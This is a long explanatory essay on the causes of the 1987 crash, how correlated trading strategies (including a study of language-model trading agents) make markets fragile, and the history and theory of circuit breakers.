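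The bill almost certainly moved takeover stocks, but its effect on the whole market is less clear. The first two announcements came in the evening, so investors could act on them as soon as New York opened the next day. By 11.00 the S&P 500 had lost 1.39 per cent on the Wednesday and 1.18 per cent on the Friday, or about 2.6 per cent in all. The other 5.5 percentage points of the two days' losses came after 11.00, and neither morning's fall is statistically significant once Mitchell and Netter double the variance to allow for a turbulent market. The market rose 2.2 per cent on the morning of 29 October and 3.0 per cent on the morning of 30 October, which would suggest a larger effect, but by then shares were also swinging sharply on days without news about the tax.

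The sums involved are another reason for caution about blaming the bill. The companies in the S&P 500 lost $233 billion of their value from 14 to 16 October. Mitchell and Netter cite an estimate that shareholders in takeover targets gained $346 billion from all takeovers between 1977 and 1986. If the bill had caused the whole loss, investors must have expected it to destroy value equal to two-thirds of a decade's takeover gains. They could have believed this, since the threat of a takeover may discipline managers who never receive a bid, but it would be a large effect for a bill that had only just passed a committee.

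The trade deficit explains less. Mitchell and Netter regressed the S&P 500's return on the surprise in 21 monthly trade announcements, with a separate term for 14 October. A deficit 1 per cent above the forecast went with a fall of 0.068 per cent in share prices. On their figures, the August deficit was 4.5 per cent above the forecast, which implies a fall of only 0.3 per cent. Even if the surprise was $1.5 billion, as the Task Force thought, the implied fall is only 0.7 per cent. Interest rates do not fit the pattern well either. They rose on Wednesday and slightly on Thursday, but fell on Friday, when shares lost most.

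Identifiable news might therefore account for 3 to 5 of the 10 percentage points that the market lost before the weekend. Mitchell and Netter found that the market had not fallen further in one, two or three days since May 1940, when German tanks broke through the French lines.

They found no news from the weekend that could justify a further loss of a fifth on Monday, and concluded that "structural factors must have played a pivotal role". In their account, the earlier decline led to Monday's partly because portfolio insurers had overdue sales to make, and partly because such a large fall was itself news to shareholders.

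### What investors remembered

Shiller's survey supports the idea that investors were reacting to the fall itself. He sent out questionnaires right after the crash, and 605 individuals and 284 institutions replied. They rated how important each of ten leading news stories had been to them personally on 19 October, and could add others. Among the 90 individuals and 55 institutions that wrote something, the most common theme was too much debt, which a third of the individuals and a fifth of the institutions mentioned. Only three institutions and no individuals mentioned the takeover tax.

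That last result is weaker evidence against Mitchell and Netter than it seems, because Shiller asked about Monday and they use the tax to explain the decline in the days before. A few specialists can also move the prices of takeover stocks without most investors knowing why.

About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the few days before Monday. Shiller argues that people had come to expect five years of rising prices to end suddenly, and that the previous week's losses led many of them to assume the end had come and sell.

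This is also a feedback loop, since people sell because prices have fallen. Informal stop-loss rules also lead investors to sell after prices fall, and about twice as many institutions reported having them as reported having formal portfolio insurance. So Shiller does not really deny the cascade, but he disputes that the invention of portfolio insurance made 1987 different. In a database of business periodicals, he found four articles mentioning the technique from 1984, 41 from 1986 and 36 from the part of 1987 before the crash. The mathematics had been available since 1972, so investors who quickly adopt whatever is useful would have started then. To Shiller, this growth looks like a fashion spreading by word of mouth and publicity.

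He also suggests that fear of a crash may have helped to make portfolio insurance popular. That would make the insurers' effect harder to measure. If the same fear led some investors to buy insurance and others to sell in a panic, the growth of insurance before the crash was partly a sign of how nervous the market already was.

The survey cannot show that investors' mood was unusual, because nobody had asked the same questions in a calm year. Plenty of investors may talk about 1929 every October. Respondents were also recalling their thoughts after the event. Shiller concedes that nobody has measured these psychological factors properly, and he cites laboratory markets run by the economist Vernon Smith in which price bubbles sometimes appeared and sometimes did not under the same conditions. The survey also counted each person equally, whereas prices depend on how much money is traded. A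 few large institutions did much of Monday's selling, and we can learn little about them from the recollections of 605 individuals.

### Looking for the cascade minute by minute

According to the cascade theory, falling futures prices pulled shares down, and falling shares then triggered more futures sales. Santoni, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, looked for signs of this in the minute-by-minute changes of the S&P 500 and its December futures on 16, 19 and 20 October. He reasoned that if the theory was right, falls in futures prices should tend to follow earlier falls, and each market's past changes should help to predict the other's.

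Santoni first tested whether changes in each market were related to its own past changes. In the share index, a fall in one minute made a fall in the next more likely, and the duration of this effect ranged from about two minutes on Friday to five on Tuesday. He found no such relation in futures, except in the first 90 minutes of Monday, when falls tended to precede rises. He then regressed changes in the index on its own past changes and found that adding past changes in futures improved the prediction. When he reversed the test, past changes in the index did not help predict futures. Pressure seemed to run from futures to shares but not from shares to futures, and this was also true in calmer times. Santoni rejected the cascade theory on this evidence.

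Out-of-date prices could explain the pattern in the share index. Suppose an index of three equally priced shares stands at 100, and bad news makes each share worth 10 per cent less. If a different share trades in each of the next three minutes, the index goes to 96.7, then 93.3, then 90. This looks like a decline feeding on itself, although the shares' value changed all at once. Futures have a single current price, so they adjust immediately and appear to lead the index.

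Santoni used this point against the cascade, but it also weakens his own test. Orders in New York normally took about two minutes to execute, but at times during the panic they took 10 to 75 minutes. A change in the published index could therefore be far out of date, and futures traders would already have reacted to whatever had caused it. Past changes in the index would then fail to predict futures prices even if falling share prices were setting off futures sales.

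His test also covers too short a time, because insurers sold in batches over hours. A loop that takes an afternoon or a weekend to complete has little effect on how prices move from one minute to the next. And if traders expect the insurers' sales, they sell beforehand, so the price drops in one step instead of a series of falls that the test could detect. Shiller notes that the theories of Grossman and Leland compress the stages of the cascade in this way. Santoni's results are good evidence against a mechanical cascade running from minute to minute, but they are little evidence against a slower cascade or one that traders anticipate.

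Santoni also found it implausible that professional managers would ignore price, as the theory requires. At about 1.30 pm on Monday, selling through futures brought in $7,500 less per contract than selling the same shares in New York. But some large portfolio insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares, so they could not get the higher price in New York.

In *Program trading and price movement* (1989), Furbush, then an economist at the SEC, divided Monday into five-minute intervals. He found that prices did not fall most when program trading was heaviest, either for portfolio insurance or for other program trading. After 1.00 pm, larger price changes tended to come when index arbitrage was below average. His later article *Program Trading in Context* compares arbitrageurs to firefighters, who turn up at fires without having caused them, and describes months of negotiation with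 the SEC over how he could word his conclusion.

The comparison suits arbitrageurs, who buy in the market where prices are lower, better than it suits insurers, who had to find buyers in a market already short of them. The result for insurers is also open to an objection that Furbush raises elsewhere. He found more program trading on volatile days during seven quiet months of 1988 and 1989, and took this to mean that the trading responds to volatility. But if trading responds to prices, a missing correlation on 19 October is no easier to interpret than a positive one. An institution that waits for a rally to sell will be most active when prices are holding up, and its sales may end the rally.

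Comparing different stocks on the same day avoids much of this difficulty. Blume, MacKinlay and Terker (1989), in *Order Imbalances and Stock Price Movements on October 19 and 20, 1987*, compared New York Stock Exchange stocks in the S&P 500 with those outside it. On Monday the S&P stocks fell seven percentage points more than the others, but they made up almost all of that difference in the first hour of trading on Tuesday. The paper also reports a strong relationship between price changes and the imbalance between buy and sell orders, both over time and across stocks.

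News about the economy should affect stocks both inside and outside the S&P index, but index arbitrage and basket sales hit mainly those in the index. Out-of-date prices are unlikely to explain why the S&P stocks fell further on Monday. If the other stocks had been slow to register the fall, they should have dropped on Tuesday to meet the S&P stocks. Instead, the S&P stocks rose to meet them. This is probably the best evidence that selling pressure, apart from any news, pushed prices down on Monday. The comparison does not identify the sellers, because mutual funds and other institutions also hold mainly large companies. It also cannot detect pressure that lowered all stocks equally.

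### Prices stayed low

If forced selling had caused the whole fall, prices should have returned to their old level once enough buyers arrived. They had not done so by the end of the year, when the Dow was only about 12 per cent above its close on 19 October. Most foreign markets were still falling at the end of October, even though they had no backlog of portfolio insurance sales.

This is a serious objection to any theory in which selling pressure explains the whole fall. It is a weaker objection to the claim that pressure explains some of it, because a rebound of 12 per cent is about what we would expect if the insurers' effect was between 3 and 17 per cent and then faded. Ten weeks is also too short a period to identify such a rebound reliably. If share prices move by 2 per cent on a typical day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 14 per cent over the 50 trading days left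 in the year. Unrelated bad news could easily have hidden a recovery of 10 per cent, and chance could have produced an apparent recovery of the same size.

Selling can also have lasting effects. If prices had been too high before the crash, perhaps because traders had misread the insurers' earlier purchases, the insurers' sales would have brought prices down to a level they were going to reach anyway. In that case the insurers affected the speed of the fall more than its size. Mitchell and Netter mention another possibility, from the economist Lawrence Harris. Before October many managers believed they could always sell as prices fell, so they were willing to pay more for shares. After the crash they no longer believed this, so they valued shares less even if companies' prospects had not changed.

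### Trigger, amplifier and breakdown

Much of the disagreement over these explanations comes from using evidence about one part of the crash to answer a question about another. For example, Mitchell and Netter are right that portfolio insurance cannot start a decline, but how much it can deepen one is a separate question.

The study of the tax bill and the daily comparison with foreign markets together make it likely that the decline began in the US, with news that justified a modest fall. Roll's betas are evidence about how much each country's market fell once the decline was under way, and they fit an American trigger as well as a global one.

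The survey and the foreign markets suggest that portfolio insurance was not the only thing that amplified a bad week into a crash. Large numbers of people sold because prices had fallen, many of them in countries where portfolio insurance was rare. Portfolio insurers still stand out among these sellers because their orders were large and easy for others to predict. Santoni's regressions rule out only the fastest form of amplification.

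The breakdown of trading on Monday and Tuesday mostly explains both the seven-point gap between the two groups of stocks and Furbush's finding that prices moved most when arbitrage was scarce. Arbitrage had failed by then, and stocks that normally move together no longer did. Such damage can disappear within hours once trading works again, as the gap did on Tuesday morning. The fall that remained at the end of the year must have had other causes, but we can't tell from the trade or price records how much of it came from an earlier overvaluation and how much from what investors learned from the crash.

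## When do similar strategies make a market fragile?

The funds that used portfolio insurance in 1987 decided separately, but they all had to sell after the same price falls, so none of them bought the others' shares. A short statistical calculation measures how much variety a group of traders loses this way.

### How many independent traders are there?

Suppose N traders each place an order, with purchases positive and sales negative. Each order has variance σ², which measures how widely it varies around its average. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) between two traders' orders is zero if the orders are unrelated and one if they always rise and fall together. To find the variance of the average order, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) terms for pairs of traders, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

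variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As more traders join, the first term shrinks because unrelated purchases and sales cancel out, but the second stays the same. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to trading agents built on language models. They found that the agents' actions were correlated, and they call the second term a "floor".

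Unrelated traders would have an average with variance σ²/N. The effective number of independent agents is the number of unrelated decision-makers whose average would vary as much as that of the actual group:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair count as about 3.3 independent agents. Increasing the number to a million barely changes this, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

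| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Suppose each of 1,000 traders typically buys or sells $1 million. If their decisions are unrelated, the group's purchases and sales typically differ by about $32 million. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the difference is about $548 million, and people outside the group have to take the other side. The same arithmetic applies outside markets, for example to employers that screen applicants with the same software.

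Fragility depends on how correlated traders are during a crash. Funds with a selling rule may trade quite differently on most days and then all sell at once when prices drop, which a correlation averaged over the year would hide. If their correlation is 0.05 on calm days and 0.9 in a crash, 1,000 funds are equivalent to about 20 independent traders on calm days and about 1.1 in a crash.

### Acting alike can also steady prices

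The formula gives the size of the group's common movement but not its direction. Ross and colleagues therefore subtract the part of each agent's order that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and apply the formula only to the remainder.

In a simplified version of their model, every agent buys λ (lambda) shares for each dollar the price is below the true value, and the price rises by δ (delta) dollars for each share in the average order. Each round of trading then multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, λ is 0.5 and δ is 1, the price goes to $110, $115 and then $117.50. In this case, the agents' identical trades quickly bring the price back toward its true value.

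The same agreement does damage if the agents are wrong about the value, because together they push the price towards the wrong number. It can also do damage if they are right but trade more heavily than the market can absorb. With λ at 1.5 and δ at 2, the price jumps from $100 to $160 and then drops to $40. In a market that absorbs orders more easily, with δ at 0.5, the same agents would move the price smoothly to $115 and then $118.75.

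In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, language-model traders that were shown the true value kept the price closer to it as their share of the market grew. When every trader also received commentary claiming that this value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error instead increased with their share, reaching five to seven times its baseline level.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

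In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds lost large amounts while the stock market as a whole was fairly calm. These funds used statistical models to choose shares. Most were "market-neutral", meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A market-neutral fund should neither gain nor lose when the whole market moves.

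Outsiders could not see the funds' positions, so Khandani and Lo (*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, 2007) simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It lost 1.16 per cent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 per cent on Wednesday and 2.86 per cent on Thursday, or 6.85 per cent in total. It gained 5.92 per cent on Friday and ended the week down only 0.43 per cent.

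Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to meet lenders' demands after losses on mortgage-related investments. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the shares it had sold short, which raised theirs. Other funds with similar positions lost money on both the shares they owned and the shares they had sold short. Some of them cut their positions too, which caused further losses.

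Borrowing made the loop much stronger. In one of Khandani and Lo's examples, a fund with $25 million of its own money supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales. A loss of 6.85 per cent on that portfolio is $6.85 million, or 27 per cent of the fund's money. To restore its original leverage, the fund has to shrink each side to about $73 million. None of these funds had bought portfolio insurance, but this is the same multiplier rule, with a multiplier of 4 and a floor of zero.

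Competition had pushed the funds to borrow more. Before trading costs, the test strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 per cent in 2007. As more funds exploited the same patterns, each needed larger positions to give its investors the returns they were used to. The market had also changed since August 1998, when Russia's default caused heavy losses at funds that traded bonds but hardly affected the test strategy.

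In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for the buyers who should have stopped the fall. They simulated a market-making strategy that buys the shares that have fallen most in the past five minutes and sells those that have risen most. It was profitable in July but lost money in the week of 6 August. On the 8th, positions held for an hour lost 0.62 per cent on average. They infer that market makers had withdrawn some of their capital, which hedge funds acting as unofficial market makers were free to do. A trader with enough money to wait would have earned 8.2 per cent from a daily version of the strategy that bought on the 8th and held for five days.

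Khandani and Lo quote press reports that Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18 per cent for the month by the 8th, and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. Funds that had cut their positions by Thursday missed part of Friday's recovery.

The evidence is indirect, as Khandani and Lo emphasise. Nobody has published the size of the forced sales or the name of the first seller, so we cannot check whether the sales were large enough to support their explanation. The best argument for it is the speed of the recovery, since bad news about hundreds of unrelated companies is unlikely to have all reversed on the same Friday. In 2007 they assumed that insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the funds involved may not have understood how many others held the same positions. Grossman similarly argued that nobody knew how much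 portfolio insurance there was in 1987.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report at length. At 2.32 pm, on a day when worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (electronically traded S&P 500 futures) worth $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, and it ignored price and time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas a previous sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

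The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell them. Between 2.41 and 2.44 the price fell by 3 per cent. For 14 seconds after 2.45 these firms mostly traded with one another, exchanging 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program was set to sell 9 per cent of trading volume, so those 27,000 contracts alone required it to sell about 2,400 more, although hardly any new buyers had appeared. Orders to buy the E-mini had dropped to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

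Many individual shares then ran out of buyers. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed much of the demand. Some firms told the investigators they feared a catastrophe they had not heard about, because so many prices had fallen at once. The uninformed investors in Gennotte and Leland's model likewise infer bad news from falling prices. Some shares traded for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels.

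In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini between 3 and 6 May. They identified 16 high-frequency traders, who accounted for a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Together with the slower market makers, they held at most 6,000, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company was selling. Their high trading volume had made the market look far deeper than it was.

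Kirilenko and colleagues also compared how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices before and during the crash, second by second, and found no significant change, though the slower market makers did change their behaviour. So prices could collapse without the high-frequency traders panicking. They kept their holdings small, as usual, and so could not absorb the 75,000 contracts that one seller needed to sell.

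The mutual fund company's share of the blame is less certain. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the company's sell orders set a minimum price, so the program was more sensitive to price than the official description suggests. The two main accounts also aren't independent, because the regulators' report drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper. And the order was too small to explain the fall, even by Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula. The speed of the sale and the simultaneous withdrawal of buyers are better explanations. Unlike in 1987 and 2007, the most harmful similarity may have been among the firms that stopped trading.

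### Currency algorithms that acted alike without doing harm

The main evidence against treating similarity as dangerous in itself comes from the foreign exchange market. EBS, a platform where banks trade euros, dollars and yen, began to admit computer traders in 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of about 60 per cent of euro-dollar trading and 80 per cent of euro-yen trading. EBS recorded which orders came from computers, so researchers did not have to infer this.

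*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) measured how similar computers' trading strategies were by how often the computers traded with each other. Two traders with the same strategy want to buy at the same moments, so they rarely trade together. If computers placed 30 per cent of the offers and accepted 30 per cent of them, for example, random matching would put computers on both sides of 9 per cent of trades. The actual share was lower than random matching would produce, which suggests that the computers' strategies were highly correlated.

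Yet the market worked better as computer trading grew. One test uses mismatches between three exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 140 yen. If it sells for 141, a trader can make a profit by buying euros with dollars and selling them for yen. Such mismatches became rarer with more computer trading, and rarer still when the computers' strategies were more alike. Chaboud and colleagues also found that computer trading reduced short-lived swings in exchange rates, but the similarity of the strategies had no significant effect on these swings.

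An earlier version of *Rise of the Machines* looked at volatility directly, using data from 2006 and 2007. Because computers might trade more when markets are calm, the researchers used changes in the number of computers connected to EBS to isolate the effect of computer trading. They found no sign that computer trading raised volatility, and if anything it lowered volatility slightly. In the minute when the US government published its monthly employment figures, computers offered a somewhat smaller share of the prices at which others could trade, but they offered a larger share over the following hour.

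A natural explanation for the favourable result is that a trader who sells euros because they are too expensive in yen makes them cheaper, which removes the reason for the trade. If a hundred traders run the same program, they just correct the mispricing faster. A portfolio insurer, by contrast, sells because prices have fallen, and the sale pushes prices down further, which leads to more selling.

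Even this market had an exception on 16 August 2007, the week after the hedge funds' losses. The yen rose sharply against the dollar in two bursts, at about 6 am and noon in New York. Many funds had borrowed yen at low interest rates to invest elsewhere and were now hurrying to repay their loans. During both bursts, computers as a group sold dollars heavily, while people's purchases and sales nearly balanced, though people traded more in total. In the afternoon people began to buy dollars, and part of the move reversed. The computers traded mainly with people during the two bursts, so the computers were acting like each other but not like the rest of the market. This diversity may partly explain why the episode was short.

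According to the abstract published in 2014, the correlation did not harm the market, "at least not on average". Crashes are rare, so an average over several years is a poor guide to them. The data also end in December 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis.

### When everyone has the same risk limit

Many institutions limit their positions by value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small fraction of days, such as one in a hundred. The estimate is roughly proportional to volatility, so a bank at its limit has to sell when volatility rises. In 2004 Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand showed in a model that such limits make prices more volatile when everyone has them, a result Kohli cites as a forerunner of his own work. Each institution takes volatility as given, although their combined sales help produce it.

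A risk limit based on volatility can force more selling than portfolio insurance does. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares, the most its limit allows when they move by 1 per cent on a typical day. It estimates volatility by a widely used method from 1996 that gives the latest day 6 per cent of the weight. If the shares then fall by 4 per cent, the estimate rises to 1.38 per cent and the limit drops to $72.5 million. The shares are now worth $96 million, so the bank has to sell more than $23 million. After the same fall, an insured fund with $100 million of shares and a multiplier of 3 would sell only $8 million.

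If the market had already been turbulent, with a typical daily move of 2 per cent, the limit would have allowed the bank to hold only $50 million of shares. The same 4 per cent fall would then have required it to sell about $2 million. Such limits therefore require the largest sales when a shock follows a calm period. Unlike portfolio insurance, the rule also requires sales after a sudden rise. A 4 per cent rise increases the volatility estimate as much as a 4 per cent fall does, so the bank sells and dampens the rise.

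Volatility-target funds choose to follow the same arithmetic. They hold fewer shares when volatility is high and more when it is low, to keep the fund's own volatility steady. Kohli quotes an older figure of up to $2 trillion under some form of volatility management. How much these funds sell on the same day depends on how similar their targets and volatility estimates are. A fund that averages volatility over six months reacts much less to one bad day than one that averages it over three weeks.

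Leveraged exchange-traded funds follow an even more predictable rule. Suppose a fund promises three times the daily return of an index and holds $1 billion of investors' money. It needs $3 billion of exposure to the index, which it usually gets through derivatives. If the index falls by 5 per cent, the fund loses $150 million and has $850 million left. It now needs $2.55 billion of exposure but has $2.85 billion, so it has to sell $300 million, normally near the end of the day. The fund is following the multiplier rule, with a multiplier of 3 and a floor of zero.

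A fund that promises the opposite of the index's return also has to sell after a fall. With $1 billion of investors' money, it would sell $100 million in the same example, because it has made a profit and needs a larger bet against the index. Investors with opposite opinions can therefore own funds that trade in the same direction, and surveys of their opinions would not reveal this similarity. Anyone who knows the funds' size can calculate their trades in advance and arrange to take the other side, which can reduce the effect on prices.

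### Diversification can make institutions alike

Wolf Wagner's *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) adds that institutions can become similar through prudence, even if they don't share a trading rule. Each institution makes itself safer by spreading its money over many investments. But if they all spread it in the same way, they end up owning the same things and are more likely to fail together.

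In a simple example, one bank lends only to homebuyers and another lends only to businesses. Each type of loan has a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent of its value and a 5 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent, and otherwise loses nothing. Losses on the two types are independent, and a bank fails if its loans lose 20 per cent or more of their total value. The table shows what happens if the banks swap half of their loans.

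| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one type of loan | 20% | 4% |
| Each bank holds half of both types | 12% | 12% |

Each bank is safer after the swap, so its managers and supervisor would approve. But the chance that both banks fail has tripled, and if they do, no healthy bank is left to buy their loans. The quantitative funds of 2007 were in a similar position. Each looked well diversified because it held hundreds of different shares, but the funds held many of the same ones.

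### Four conditions for harm

These cases suggest that similar strategies are dangerous when four conditions hold together: the traders react to a common trigger, their reaction strengthens that trigger, too few outside buyers have money available, and the group reacts faster than more buyers can arrive.

| Case | Common trigger | Does the reaction strengthen it? | Buyers outside the group | Time for the fall |
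|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers, 1987 | Falling share prices | Yes | Market makers with little capital, wary investors | Four trading days |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Losses on shared positions | Yes | Market makers, who probably withdrew | Three days |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Trading volume for the large seller, price moves for firms that paused | Yes | Traders willing to hold few contracts | Minutes |
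| Currency arbitrage, 2003–07 | Mismatched exchange rates | No | Many human dealers | No fall |

The second condition separates the currency algorithms from the rest. They shared a trigger and were faster than anyone else, but their trades removed the mismatch that had triggered them. The third and fourth conditions are harder to judge in advance, because buyers who trade on ordinary days may leave when prices start to move, as they seem to have done in 2007 and 2010.

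The conditions are matters of degree, and more of one can make up for less of another, because the loop gain depends on how much the group sells relative to what others will buy. A thousand identical funds that together own a thousandth of the market can do little harm, but moderately similar funds that own a third of it might do a lot. So there is no single level of correlation above which a market becomes unsafe.

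Three of the four cases are famous because something went wrong, so the conditions help explain how similar strategies cause harm but don't show how likely that harm is.

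## Do circuit breakers calm a falling market?

Similar selling rules do the most damage when sales arrive faster than buyers with money. A circuit breaker gives buyers time to arrive by automatically halting or limiting trading once prices have moved by a set amount. In October 1987, the order system jammed, trading halted without a plan and some dealers stopped responding. The Brady Commission, formally the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, called these disruptions "ad hoc circuit breakers". Since markets would stop anyway in a severe enough panic, it wanted exchanges to decide in advance when and how to stop them. It conceded that halts can trap investors who want to sell and interfere with hedging.

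Economists still disagree about whether halts work as the commission hoped, largely because traders who see one coming may rush to sell before it.

### From 250 points to 7 per cent

The table follows the history in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current US rules permanent. All falls are measured from the previous day's close.

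| Rule from | Index | Falls that halt trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| Early 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of the day (different in the afternoon) |
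| April 2013 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The early rules halted trading after the Dow fell by a fixed number of points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt. They were triggered on only one day, 27 October 1997. The Dow took five hours to fall 350 points, or 4.5 per cent, and trading stopped at 2.36 pm. Trading resumed at 3.06, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. This triggered a second halt, which closed the market half an hour early.

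SEC staff concluded that the halts had been unnecessary. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) notes that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that the staff saw little sign that buyers had run out. Many in the industry also suspected that the second trigger had added to the selling after the first halt, because it was so close and reaching it would end trading for the day. The 1998 rules reserved halts for what the SEC called "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

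Those rules did not halt trading in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, just short of the 10 per cent trigger. A slightly deeper fall would not have halted trading either, because that trigger stopped applying at 2.30 pm, two minutes before the crash began. Regulators responded by lowering the thresholds, replacing the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and allowing the two shorter halts to start until 3.25 pm.

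### Price bands for single shares

The Flash Crash also showed that individual shares can collapse while the index stays above its threshold. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause in any covered share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as HousingWire reported. The pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, and a single mistaken trade could trigger it. In 2012 the SEC therefore approved price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which block such trades. Both the bands and the new market-wide rule began as one-year pilots, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*.

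The bands work in five steps:

1. A central data system calculates a reference price for each share, normally its average price over the previous five minutes.
2. The system sets a band around that price. For most of the day it is 5 per cent either way for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares.
3. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the band.
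4. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band and nobody buys, a 15-second countdown starts. The same happens in reverse at the top.
5. If those orders are still waiting after 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists it collects orders and reopens trading with an auction at a single price.

A share with a reference price of $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If it trades at $97 on average over the next five minutes, the band moves to about $92 to $102. Because the bands limit only how fast a share can fall, it can lose half its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The market-wide rule limits how far the market can fall, regardless of speed.

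### Why buyers might return during a pause

In 1991 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, who had both worked on the Brady Commission's staff, made the theoretical case for halts. Their argument concerns buyers who know roughly what shares are worth but not what price they will pay.

Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $90 and sees it quoted at $85. On a normal day, a buy order would fill at about $85. In a panic the quote may be out of date, and the order could fill at $75 or $95, depending on how many other orders arrive first. Some investors will stay away because of this risk, even though the average price is attractive. Their absence makes the price more erratic, which drives away others. Arbitrageurs faced this problem on 19 October 1987.

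During a halt, the exchange can collect orders, publish the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and reopen at one price for everybody. Investors can then offer to buy at $85 or less, knowing roughly how many others are doing the same. The argument requires that such buyers exist, have money available, and learn something during the pause. In a laboratory experiment, *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* found that halts can leave participants better off when good information arrives during the halt, because individuals may not otherwise wait for it.

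### Why traders might sell before a halt

The opposing argument is that a circuit breaker can deepen a fall. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that people who have to trade may bring their trades forward if they fear a halt. A fund that has to raise $100 million today might prefer to sell half the shares in the morning and half in the afternoon. If a halt could prevent the afternoon sale, it sells them all in the morning, before the afternoon's buyers have arrived. The price falls further, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this pull towards the threshold the magnet effect.

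*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect in a market where nobody has to sell and everyone can always find a buyer. Investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. In the main example of the 2017 version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, the optimists start with 90 per cent of the wealth. News moves the expected dividend by 3 per cent on a typical day, and the pessimists expect growth to be 2 percentage points a day lower than the optimists do. If the price falls by 5 per cent, the market closes for the rest of the day.

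Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth, so it stays close to the optimists' valuation. With one, an optimist who has borrowed to buy shares and cannot sell during a halt might end the day owing more than the shares are worth. Optimists therefore refuse to hold any shares on credit when the market closes, and the pessimists have to buy those shares. When the price fall triggers the halt, the price has to match the pessimists' valuation, however little of the total wealth they own.

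Since everyone can foresee this, the price starts to move towards the pessimists' valuation before the halt. Bad news lowers the expected dividend, and it now also brings forward the moment when the pessimists will set the price.

| At the threshold | A quarter of the way through the day | Three-quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility without a circuit breaker | about 3% | about 3% |
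| Daily volatility with one | 6% | 4.5% |
| Largest reduction in the price | 1.2% | 0.3% |

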